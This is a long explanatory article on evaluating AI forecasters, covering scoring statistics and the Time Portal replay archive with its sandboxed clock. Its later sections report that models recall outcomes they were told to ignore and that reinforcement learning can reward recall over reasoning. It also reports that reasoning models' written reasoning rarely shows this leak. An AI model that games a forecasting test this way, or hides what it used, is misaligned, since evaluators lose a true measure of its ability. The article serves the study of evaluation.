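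The choice of questions can decide which model ranks first. Google's PaLM 2 scored well (0.050) on events that did not happen and badly (0.341) on those that did, because it gave most events a low probability. Such a model would look intelligent on a test where few of the events happen. Lee and colleagues found a more extreme case in FreeCiv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. The models' ranking on rare events had a correlation of −0.70 with their ranking on more uncertain events, so models that ranked higher on one tended to rank lower on the other. Models that gave low probabilities to everything did well on the rare events and badly on the rest.

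### How many questions it takes

On any single question, luck affects a forecaster's score much more than skill does. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 65% chance and another gives it 75%. The first scores 0.06 worse if the event happens and 0.14 better if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the two do equally well on average, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

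Averaging over many questions reduces the luck, but slowly. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, the standard error of its average over *n* independent questions is 0.1/√n. By convention, researchers treat a gap as real when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces so large a gap only one time in twenty. For a mean gap of 0.01, this requires

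$$\frac{0.01}{0.1/\sqrt n}=1.96\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=19.6^2\approx 384$$

Epochal tested Time Portal on 347 market questions, slightly fewer than the 384 needed for a measured gap of 0.01 to reach the threshold. A gap of 0.02 would need only 96. A careful tester would want more than 384 questions, because if the true gap is exactly 0.01, the measured gap will be smaller about half the time and miss the threshold. Detecting a true gap of 0.01 four times out of five takes about 785 questions.

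This arithmetic assumes that the questions are independent, and they often aren't. For example, a national polling error would affect questions about ten states in the same election. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, each group provides only as much evidence as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent questions. The tester then needs about 1,075 questions instead of 384. Asking the same question with several deadlines creates a similar problem. Karger and colleagues obtained 498 scores from 200 questions this way, but those scores provide less evidence than 498 separate questions would.

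Contests on the forecasting website Metaculus show how wide the margins of error can be. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters led a team of bots by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 21.8. The next quarter they led by 8.9 points, with an interval from a 1-point lead for the bots to an 18.8-point lead for the professionals. These intervals overlap too much to tell whether the bots had improved.

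### Do intelligent people forecast better?

The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed over 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's participants on 199 questions. Participants chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each person's score only with other people's scores on the same question.

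Forecasting skill was stable. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the rest of the tournament, the two groups differed by an average of more than half a standard deviation.

Intelligence, which the team measured with puzzles and short reasoning tests, predicted accuracy only modestly. These are the correlations with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

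| What the researchers measured | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frequency of updating forecasts | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Intelligence (combined tests) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge (combined tests) | 0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so intelligence accounted for about 5% of the differences in accuracy. The figure is probably higher for the whole population, because the participants were nearly all clever. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and their average on a three-question reasoning test was close to that of MIT students. Intelligence predicts less within such a group, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players.

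The effects of teamwork and training are a bigger problem for Epochal's thesis. The researchers assigned people to teams and training at random, so they could tell that both improved accuracy, and both are unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent. The figure for updating is harder to interpret, because people who revise a forecast can use newer information. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared but the link with intelligence remained.

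Intelligence also predicted accuracy less well as the tournament went on. Scores on a pattern-recognition test had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions, but only 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy, but that a forecaster's track record became the better predictor as it grew longer.

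A newer project has found a much stronger link by using tests that resemble forecasting. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from a team led by Mark Himmelstein at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. But the test includes real forecasting questions, so part of this result comes from using people's forecasting to predict their forecasting. A participant in the Good Judgment Project described an earlier version in a post, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, in the newsletter Telling the Future. In that version, the cognitive tasks alone explained roughly 40% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.63. These tasks included continuing a pattern, revising a probability after new evidence, and recognizing that 1 in 10 is more than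 9 in 100.

Two abilities in the test, using base rates and reasoning about new evidence, predicted forecasting accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. Forecasting therefore seems to be partly a specialised skill. A forecasting score would then reflect that skill as well as general intelligence, which helps explain how a brilliant mathematician can forecast badly.

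### Do capable models forecast better?

Among AI models, the link with general ability is usually stronger. In the original ForecastBench study, Karger and colleagues tested 17 models of the GPT-4 era and compared their Brier scores with results from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was −0.68, negative because lower Brier scores are better. The correlation between Brier scores and the logarithm of the computing power used in training was −0.67.

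They extended both trends to estimate when a model would match superforecasters. The trend in computing power gave an estimate of 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, with a 95% interval from about 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁹. The trend was real, but that interval is too wide to use for planning.

Later studies use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public tests into one scale. The first version of the simulated benchmark, which Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, published in June, used only FreeCiv and scored each forecast against a single outcome. Its correlation with the index was 0.48 in size over 30 models. By November the researchers had added Micropolis and a disease simulator and switched to scoring against many replays, and the correlation for the combined score was 0.86. They also compared three benchmarks of real events with the index, using rank correlations,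 which compare only the order of the models:

| Forecasting test | Models | Rank correlation with the index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| ForecastBench-Sim (November) | 24 | 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.93 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.88 |

These results support the view that forecasting reflects general ability. The figures are probably higher than those for people partly because models differ much more from one another. A frontier model from 2026 is better at nearly everything than a small model from 2025, and the gap between them is wider than the gap between two graduates.

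The same results make it harder to argue that forecasting is the *best* measure. If an index of ordinary tests puts models in almost the same order, a developer could use that index instead of waiting for events to happen. Forecasting would need to measure something the index doesn't, and the evidence that it does is weak. After adjusting for the index, Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25 between their simulated benchmark and the three real ones, and all three intervals included zero. Even between two of the real benchmarks, ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, the correlation is only 0.60, so a model's measured "ability to predict the future" depends somewhat on who picks the questions.

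High scores don't always require high capability. In the disease simulator, standard textbook equations for epidemics predicted infections better than 17 of the 24 models. In FreeCiv, no model beat the base rate from other games on the more uncertain questions. The base rate had an unfair advantage because it drew on games the models never saw, but its result also shows that a forecaster with the right data can score well with little reasoning.

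### Compared with a fixed exam

Forecasting has a clear advantage over ordinary AI exams, whose questions and answers tend to end up in training data. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, writes that ForecastBench doesn't carry this risk because its outcomes aren't yet known. Karger and colleagues add that developers' stated knowledge cutoffs can be wrong and that companies have financial reasons to exaggerate their results. If the events are still undecided when a model is tested, nobody has to trust its developer on either point.

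The supply of questions doesn't run out either. ForecastBench began with a bank of 6,435 questions, and a program adds new ones every night. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues that matching the best people won't exhaust the test, since AI systems could go on to surpass them. That is true, but new questions don't remove irreducible uncertainty, and as scores approach the floor it sets, separating two systems takes more and more questions.

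Forecasting tests are slow to score. A new system waits 50 days for a place on ForecastBench's main ranking, and some of the original questions have deadlines ten years away, whereas a maths exam can be marked in minutes. Forecasting tests also cover only what somebody publicly records and can settle by a written rule. ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and databases of things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts, and accelxr thinks it gives too much weight to security and defence. Questions about whether a new drug design will work or whether a proof has a gap rarely come up.

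Simulations avoid the wait for outcomes and can supply unlimited new questions. But even a complicated game is far simpler than the world, and Lee and colleagues write that nobody has yet tested whether forecasting skill learned in a simulation carries over to real events. Questions about the past are just as quick to score and concern real events, but a fair test has to hide from the forecaster everything written afterwards.

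## How Time Portal rebuilds the web of a past date

Search improves AI forecasts so much that a test on past events is hardly realistic without it. But search is also the easiest way for a model to find out what happened. Researchers call it *temporal leakage* when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster by any route. *Hindcast* (2026), a paper on replaying prediction markets, names search as one of the main routes, because a model can turn up reports written after the event.

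Search engines such as Google can limit results to pages from before a chosen date, but this filter often lets later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested such filtering on forecasting questions about the past. For 71% of the questions, the filtered results included at least one page with substantial later information, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. A language model got a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.108 with these pages and 0.242 with pages without later information. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

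The filter fails because it uses the date Google assigns to a page, but the link opens the page's current version. A newspaper may publish an article on Monday, add the result of a vote on Wednesday and leave Monday's date at the top. Even if nobody edits the article, the related stories beside it may show today's headlines.

Time Portal avoids this by giving the agent old copies of pages instead of today's pages with old dates.

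### A question from 31 December 1995

A screenshot of Time Portal in Le Monde Informatique's report shows a question about whether a computer can beat a chess champion, with the date set to 31 December 1995. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was then six weeks away from a match against IBM's Deep Blue. He had lost to a chess program in 1994, but only in a fast game, and no computer had beaten a reigning champion at normal tournament speed. Deep Blue won the first game on 10 February 1996, lost the match 4–2, and won the rematch in May 1997. The right answer depends on whether the question is about a game or a match, and on its deadline.

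An agent can connect to Time Portal through a command-line tool, Rust and Python libraries, or a server for MCP, a common standard for connecting language models to tools (Faisal, 2026, *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million*). Once connected, the agent has three tools, which Epochal calls Search, Fetch and Sandbox.

The agent might begin by searching for "Kasparov computer match". Search looks only through text that existed by the chosen moment and returns a list of pages. The agent picks one and passes its address to Fetch, which returns the saved version that was current at that moment. To estimate Kasparov's chances from the players' past results, the agent can write a short program and run it in the Sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. At the end it states a probability.

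### Seventy-two seconds too late

Most web archives hold several copies of a page, but rarely one from the exact moment requested. Suppose an agent's clock is set to noon, and the archive has copies of a news page from 9:00 and from 72 seconds after noon. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, returns the copy nearest in time, which is the later one. According to 量子位, Time Portal rejects that copy and returns the one from 9:00. If there were no earlier copy, it would report that the page doesn't exist.

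If *T* is the chosen moment and *t*₁, *t*₂, … are the times of the saved copies, the two rules are

$$\text{Wayback Machine: the } t_i \text{ with the smallest } |t_i-T|\qquad\qquad\text{Time Portal: the largest } t_i\le T$$

雷峰网 points out that if a copy of an old page is a few hours off, it doesn't matter to people browsing out of curiosity. But an error of 72 seconds can matter to a forecaster, because an election result or a lottery draw can be announced in that time.

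For years, the Memento Project has offered a standard way to request old web pages. It extends HTTP, the rules by which browsers and web servers communicate, so that a browser can request a page from a given date, much as it can already request a page in French. A server that supports the standard replies with a saved copy and the time of that copy. Most public web archives support it, so the same request can draw on many collections. But each server chooses which copy best fits the date, and some choose the nearest, which may have been saved after that date. A developer who builds a forecasting test on Memento has to check the time of every copy and discard the late ones.

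Time Portal's search is harder to build than its 72-second rule, which takes a few lines of code to check. Memento and the Wayback Machine work best for users who already know a page's address, and a forecasting agent usually doesn't.

The strict rule can also give an agent outdated pages, because it can only replace newer information with older information. If an archive saved a page every six months, an agent at a random moment gets a copy that is three months old on average, although anyone online at the time could have read the current version. Le Monde Informatique reports that Time Portal is accurate to the minute on the busiest sites. On other sites, an agent may have less information than a well-informed person had at the time.

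### A computer that believes the date

Old web pages are not enough if the agent can also run programs. It could ask the operating system for the date, or download a file from the live internet. 雷峰网 describes four layers of protection in the Sandbox:

- Epochal changes the clock in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, so every program sees the chosen date.
- The version of Ubuntu (a popular edition of Linux), the system libraries and the command-line tools all date from the chosen period.
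- The services from which programmers install software, such as pip for Python and npm for JavaScript, offer only what they offered at that moment.
- All network traffic passes through Time Portal's gateway, so a program that requests a web page gets the old copy too.

The restriction on software keeps later information from leaking in through packages, many of which contain data. For example, a current time-zone database records that Mexico gave up daylight saving time in October 2022, which would give away the answer to a forecasting question from that spring.

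雷峰网's claim that an agent in this Sandbox cannot tell whether it is in the real past or a simulation may be nearly true for a date in 2026, but it can't be true for the chess question, which is set on 31 December 1995. Ubuntu first appeared in 2004, pip in 2008 and npm in 2010, so an agent that checked its operating system would find either software that didn't exist yet or something other than Ubuntu. Language-model agents didn't exist in 1995 either, so the agent's own existence would be evidence of a simulation.

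This matters less than it may seem. Epochal hides the date partly because an agent that realises it is replaying history could answer from memory. But a model that learned about Deep Blue in pre-training still has that knowledge when its clock is set to 1995, and no change to the Sandbox can remove it.

### Thirty years of versions

A database of page versions usually stores when each version became current and when it stopped being current. Each time a page changes, the system has to add the new version and fill in the end time of the old one. When billions of changes arrive at once, these updates to old versions easily go wrong.

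Epochal stores only the start time of each page version. It adds new versions to the end of the record and never edits existing entries, a design called append-only. To find the page for a given moment, it takes the latest entry from before that moment. 雷峰网 reports that this change removed about half of the version-tracking code and made lookups about twice as fast. But a page that its owner deleted in March has no end time, so an agent in June can still read it unless Epochal also adds an entry for the deletion.

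Epochal also required that searching the past be as fast as searching the present. This is difficult because the web of 1998 was tiny compared with today's, and its pages are scattered through an enormous index. Time Portal therefore chooses whether to select by period or look up the word first, according to how many pages the period has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index holds a trillion versions of pages, that 50 million of them are from before 1999, and that 400 million contain the word "chess". For an agent in 1998, looking up the word first would produce 400 million candidates, nearly all of them too recent, while selecting the period first leaves only 50 million to check. For an agent in 2026, almost every version is old enough, so selecting by period would rule out very little and it is better to look up the word first.

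Keyword search misses pages that express the same idea in other words, so Time Portal also uses vector search, which turns each text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Comparing a query with every vector in a huge index would take too long, so search engines normally check only a selection of likely matches. This shortcut fails for periods with few pages, because nearly everything in the selection is too recent and the date rule removes it. 雷峰网 writes that for such periods, Time Portal compares the query with every page instead.

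That gives an agent in 1995 a much better search engine than any person had. AltaVista, one of the first to search the full text of a large part of the web, had opened two weeks before the date of the chess question. It had about 16 million pages and matched words rather than meanings. Vector search could also bring in some hindsight. The program that computes the vectors probably learned from recent text, which often mentions Deep Blue together with beating the champion, so it might rank pages about Deep Blue above pages about rival machines for reasons nobody had in 1995. The date rule would not prevent this, since every page in the results would be old enough.

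### Removing copies with MinHash

News agencies sell the same article to hundreds of sites, and editors change headlines several times a day. If Epochal kept every copy, the duplicates would enlarge the index and displace other pages from the search results. Epochal removes them with MinHash, which estimates how much two texts overlap without comparing them in full.

The headlines "Deep Blue beats Kasparov in Philadelphia" and "Deep Blue beats Kasparov in opener" each contain five pairs of neighbouring words. They share four of these pairs ("Deep Blue", "Blue beats", "beats Kasparov" and "Kasparov in") and contain six distinct pairs between them. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs, is 4/6, or about 0.67.

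MinHash assigns every word pair a scrambled number, always the same number for the same pair, and keeps only the smallest number from each text. Each of the six pairs is equally likely to have the smallest number of all. If one of the four shared pairs has it, both headlines keep the same number. If one of the other two has it, they keep different numbers. The chance of a match is therefore exactly the overlap. For two texts with sets of word pairs *A* and *B*,

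$$\Pr\big[\min h(A)=\min h(B)\big]=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

where *h* is the scrambling function. One match or mismatch reveals little, so the system repeats the process with many scrambling functions and counts the matches. With 128 of them, the two headlines would match about 85 times, and the estimate of their overlap would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Each page needs only 128 stored numbers, however long its text.

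量子位 reports that Epochal rewrote this calculation in Rust and made it about ten times faster per processor core. According to 雷峰网, the clean-up removed nearly half of the material. Epochal saves a new version of a page only when its main text changes substantively, and ignores corrected punctuation, new page layouts and copies on other sites.

For forecasting, though, even a very small change can matter. Suppose a 600-word article changes "the board will vote on Friday" to "the board rejected the merger on Friday", so that the two versions have an overlap of about 0.99. If the system treats them as the same and keeps the old text, an agent that arrives the following week won't learn of the decision. If it keeps the new text under the old date, an agent from before the vote will read the result. Merging copies also hides how widely a story spread, and a rumour in forty newspapers can mean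 something different from a rumour in one.

### How big the archive is

Epochal's announcement refers to "trillions of pages", while most reports give a figure of just over one trillion. TEKIOS's *Epochal es una plataforma de agentes de IA que analiza el internet* (2026) gives "un billón", which looks like "one billion" but means one trillion in English.

量子位 gives the most detailed figures, with more than 7 trillion URLs tracked and more than 1 trillion historical pages stored, from 1996 to 2026. A URL is only a page's address, and a crawler, the program that collects web pages, can record one from a link without opening the page. The "trillions" in the announcement fit the number of URLs better than the number of stored pages.

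If a stored page means one saved version, at most about one in seven of the addresses can have a saved version, and the real share must be lower because popular pages have many. Some of the missing addresses will be duplicates or junk. The archive is still enormous. For comparison, the Internet Archive announced in October 2025 that the Wayback Machine had saved its trillionth page, after nearly thirty years.

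### The replay test

Epochal's test on 347 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket involved more than the two runs that produced the 0.98. Agents first forecast the questions with the live web. A few weeks later, when the answers were known, agents forecast them again under three conditions, only one of which used Time Portal. 量子位 gives the results:

| Web access in the repeat run | Correlation with the original errors | Approximate 95% interval |
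|---|---|---|
| Time Portal, set to the moment of the original forecast | 0.98 | 0.975 to 0.984 |
| Today's web | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| No web | 0.49 | 0.41 to 0.57 |

The intervals follow from the number of questions and treat them as independent, so they are somewhat too narrow.

The agents with today's web made almost no errors, because they could look up the answers. Those without any web made clearly larger errors than in the original run. Their errors still had a correlation of 0.49 with the original ones, because an outcome that surprises a forecaster with the news will usually surprise one without it. The baseline for Time Portal's correlation is therefore 0.49 rather than zero, and the correlation is still very high by that standard.

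A correlation can hide some problems. If every error in the repeat run had been exactly half as large as the original, the correlation would have been a perfect 1, although the agents must have learned something they shouldn't have known. 量子位 gives no average error for the Time Portal run, which would rule this out. A leak that affected only some questions is another matter. Suppose the agents found the answer to a random share *s* of the questions, so that their error there fell to zero, and repeated their original error exactly on the rest. If the average error is about as large as its standard deviation, the correlation would be

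$$\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{1+s}}$$

This falls to 0.98 when *s* is about 2%, or seven questions out of 347. More answers could have leaked if they were mainly to easy questions, on which the error was already small, but the calculation suggests that Time Portal leaked very few. In the study of filtered search, Google's date filter leaked the answer to 41% of questions.

Language models include some randomness, so two runs of the same agent on the live web at the same moment would also differ a little. Comparing two such runs would show the highest correlation that Time Portal could reach. Epochal does not seem to have made this comparison, since 量子位 lists only the original run and the three repeats. The omission matters little here, because even a perfect copy of the web could not have produced a correlation of 0.98 if the agents' results varied a lot between runs. The highest possible correlation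 is therefore probably between 0.98 and 1.

Repeated live runs would be more useful for working out why the agents were so consistent. Kalshi and Polymarket publish their prices, and an agent that roughly repeats the current price will give nearly the same forecast twice if Time Portal has saved that one page. The test would then be much weaker evidence about the rest of the archive. Epochal could settle this by repeating the test with the market prices blocked.

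Constantin describes the 0.98 as a match between the forecasts, while the Chinese reports describe it as a match between the errors. Either way, it measures consistency, so a bad forecaster who makes the same mistakes twice would get the same score as a good one.

All the questions also came from a short period in 2026 and were about subjects popular enough for people to bet on. The web covers such subjects heavily, and Epochal's own crawler was probably already running, so the test didn't measure how well Time Portal reproduces the web of 1998. The answers couldn't have been in the models' training data, because the events were still undecided when the first run took place. That makes the comparison fair, but it also means the result doesn't apply to questions like the chess one, whose answer appears many times in every current model's training data.

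### Gaps, wrong dates and an unnamed source

量子位 reports that the archive starts in 1996, but Epochal's chess example is set on 31 December 1995. The Internet Archive also began collecting in 1996. Under the strict rule, an agent set to the chess example's date should find almost nothing, unless Epochal has obtained earlier copies or accepts the dates stated on the pages.

The accuracy of the rebuilt web depends greatly on whether Time Portal uses the date a crawler saved a page or the date printed on it. If a crawler saved a page on 4 May 1998, its text certainly existed on that day. A printed date is much weaker evidence, because the owner may have edited the text since. The 72-second rule is reliable only if the times it compares are accurate, and a 2026 copy of an article dated 1998 would pass it.

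量子位 reports that Epochal's crawler can fetch more than 10 billion pages a day. At that rate, it would have collected about 900 billion pages in the 90 days the team took to build Time Portal, close to the size of the whole archive, but they would all have been copies of the web of 2026. Anything older must come from a collection that somebody else made at the time, or from present-day copies of old pages. Constantin and Faisal both report that Epochal hasn't said where the archive came from or whether it has licences for the pages. Faisal treats this as a legal risk, since courts are still deciding cases about the use of copyrighted text for training. It matters just as much for accuracy, because users can't judge the dates without knowing who recorded them.

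Old archives also have systematic gaps. Early crawlers followed links, so they found popular pages and missed obscure ones, and they couldn't enter sites that required a password. A collection assembled today has a further bias, because people take more trouble to preserve what turned out to be important. The same problem arises when investors test trading strategies only on companies that still exist, since leaving out the bankrupt ones makes the strategies look better than they are. If more pages about Deep Blue survived than pages about forgotten chess computers, the agent's search results would favour the eventual winner, even if every date in the archive were correct.

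Outsiders can check some of this. They could count how many front-page stories from a printed 1998 newspaper appear in Time Portal's search, or compare Time Portal's copies with those in an independent archive. Epochal offers a limited free version, though 量子位's reporter tried it and found that it worked only in the United States.

### Similar tools

Other companies have built parts of such a system. Keenable, which sells web search for AI agents, has a product called Time Machine that searches old snapshots of web pages. Keenable's general index covers more than 100 billion documents, about a tenth as many as Epochal reports, although the company doesn't say how many of them have old versions. Chalk lets companies do something similar with their own records. A developer starts a sandbox with a cutoff date, and a gateway passes that date to every tool and database the agent uses, so that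 each responds as it would have then.

The work closest to Epochal's replay test is by Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), whose Agentic Time Machine approximately rebuilds past states of the web. They found that forecasting agents' scores in this environment correlated strongly with their live scores on FutureX, the benchmark that Musk had praised. Two teams using different tools have now reported that replaying recent events can substitute for waiting for new ones.

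FutureSearch uses replays for most of its development work but not for its final results. It explains in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that it treats live tournaments as the authoritative test because it can't grade its own work in them. Epochal's replay test has had no such outside check so far.

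## Models that already know how history turned out

Suppose an agent in Time Portal is given the date 15 August 2008 and asked whether the investment bank Lehman Brothers will file for bankruptcy by the end of September. Its searches return what people could read that day, such as reports of Lehman's losses on mortgages and of the rescue of a smaller rival, Bear Stearns, in March. These reports don't establish whether Lehman will file. But if the agent's language model was trained on text up to 2026, that text described Lehman's bankruptcy of 15 September thousands of times, and the agent can give a probability of 99% without searching.

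*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes *feature leakage*, where later information reaches a model through the material it reads, from *parametric leakage*, where the information is already in the model's parameters, the numbers set during pre-training. Time Portal's search and sandbox protect only against feature leakage.

Limiting web search by date can even push an agent to rely on its memory. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) had agents fill in missing words in the abstracts of scientific papers, using Google with a date limit. One abstract was about the Denisovans, extinct relatives of modern humans. When the search was limited to dates before 2008, the agent found nothing useful, reasoned that the work wasn't yet known, and completed the abstract from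 memory. The instructions allowed this, but a forecasting agent that did the same would be cheating.

### Rewarding recall

Reinforcement learning, the method Epochal plans to use, could make the problem worse. In a common version, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the model estimates 15% from the evidence in some attempts at the Lehman question, but gives 97% in others because its training data included the bankruptcy. The Brier scores are 0.72 and 0.0009, so training strengthens whatever produced the 97%. The reward is the same whether the model reached 97% by reasoning or by recall. After many such questions, the model might mainly have become better at recalling past outcomes, which won't help with a question about 2027.

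A model doesn't need to remember the exact outcome to benefit. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a blend of the honest forecast *H* and the outcome *Y*, where *w* is the weight on the outcome:

$$P=(1-w)H+wY\quad\Rightarrow\quad (P-Y)^2=(1-w)^2(H-Y)^2$$

Memory therefore removes a share 1 − (1 − *w*)² of the honest Brier score, which is 75% when *w* is one half. For example, an honest forecast of 40% for an event that happened scores 0.36. If a vague memory moves that forecast halfway to the truth, it becomes 70% and scores 0.09. Even when *w* is 0.3, memory removes about half of the score.

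By the same formula, memory helps most on events that surprised people at the time and that the training text covers heavily, such as the crash of 2008.

### Before and after the cutoff

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 477 questions from Metaculus. About 200 had been decided before any of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the rest were decided after all of them. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. People forecasting on Metaculus scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions were hardly more difficult.

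The researchers also told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. This closed 48% of the gap overall, with 91% closed on business questions and 33% on politics. The researchers suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't solve the problem either, and it made the leak harder to see. Three of the nine were reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Their written reasoning contained no reference to later information in 98.8% of cases, but a gap of 0.097 remained, compared with 0.067 for the other six. The larger gap is what one would expect if rewards for correct answers encourage recall, but the two groups differ in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

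Some violations were obvious. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to forecast whether any country would join NATO in 2023, it gave a probability of 100% and cited votes that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments held that March.

Zhang and Stadie object to this kind of before-and-after comparison because a model legitimately has more information about the months near its cutoff, and that information gradually goes out of date. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions decided at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have the answers in its training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on earlier questions than on later ones, by up to 0.061. So outdated information could explain part of the gap that Li and colleagues measured.

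The objection also weakens one of the checks in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. GPT-5.1's training text stopped in September 2024, while DeepSeek's ran into January 2025 and so could have included the answers. But DeepSeek's training text also covered about four more months of news, which would have helped it even without the answers.

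A sudden jump in error at the cutoff is better evidence of remembered outcomes, because a model's knowledge goes stale gradually but its memory of outcomes ends abruptly. Li and colleagues found jumps of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, each at the model's own cutoff, but they compared whole quarters, so staleness may explain part of the jumps. Zhang and Stadie found only one clear jump among the frontier models they tested. They found no significant leak at the cutoff in five models that had looked contaminated on the simple comparison.

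That doesn't tell us much about 2008, because people keep writing about an event for years afterward. A model has read far more about the collapse of Lehman Brothers than about events just before its training cutoff.

In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested memory of older events directly. They gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen strong quarter as more likely to be strong than a randomly chosen weak one. Blind guessing scores 0.5, but models whose training text ended too early to include most of the answers still scored up to 0.64, because a general impression of an era helps. Six of seven modern models did significantly better than a set of models that couldn't know the answers. When the researchers compared each quarter only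 with the same quarter in other years, the modern models scored between 0.70 and 0.82 because they remembered which years had been good ones.

This memory made little difference in a practical task. When the models read Federal Reserve documents and a separate statistical program used their readings to estimate growth, hindsight changed the typical error by only a few per cent, which was not statistically significant. The models were judging things like how worried the central bank sounded, so knowing the outcome was little help, whereas a forecasting question is about the outcome itself.

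### Questions written with hindsight

Even a model whose training data doesn't include the outcomes can infer some answers from the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a tester in 2025 knows the answer and might include the question. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can work out the answer, because the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could only have been decided before then if she had died.

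Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. One question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could be in a set of questions decided by January 2024 only if the war had already begun. The remedy is to keep only questions that could have been settled by now whichever way they turned out. This removes few of Epochal's questions, since most deadlines in a thirty-year archive have passed.

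Questions that people or programs write later from news reports are a more serious problem, because newspapers mostly report what happened. One question in a dataset of this kind is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless a body had been found. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in the same way, although they call the judgement subjective. Simple classifiers answered more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly using such clues.

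Other questions never get written. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, and a program that builds questions from the news won't produce one about its revenue that autumn. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked a forecaster that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

Kalshi and Polymarket opened only in the 2020s, so somebody will have to write most of the questions for Time Portal's earlier years. A person in 2026 who writes questions about August 2008 will think of Lehman before any of the banks that survived. If half of the resulting bank questions involve banks that failed, a model trained on them will learn that troubled banks fail about half the time. Only 25 of the more than 8,000 insured banks in the United States failed in 2008. Epochal could have a language model write the questions from inside Time Portal, using only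 pages from before the date, but that model's training data would also include what happened in 2008.

### Waiting for new events

The simplest way to exclude remembered outcomes is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff, as Epochal did in its replay test. This works if the cutoff is accurate, but Paleka and colleagues warn against trusting the stated date. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about events in November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. They concede that this may have been a good guess, since a visit was already under discussion in October.

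A model's release date is the only safe starting point for test questions, provided nobody updates the model or its standing instructions afterwards. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated training cutoff, but they note that the time between cutoff and release has been shrinking. The newest models tend to have the latest cutoffs and therefore the fewest usable questions. A comparison of several models can use only events after the latest of their cutoffs.

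A few months also contain only a few major events, which affect many questions at once. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 facing a long list of questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would estimate each probability under either winner of the presidential election and average the two. One who assumes that a particular candidate will win has roughly an even chance of scoring better on the whole list. Over thirty years, such gambles would fail often enough to reveal a bad forecaster, but over five months a single lucky one could put that forecaster in first place.

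### Training on text that stops

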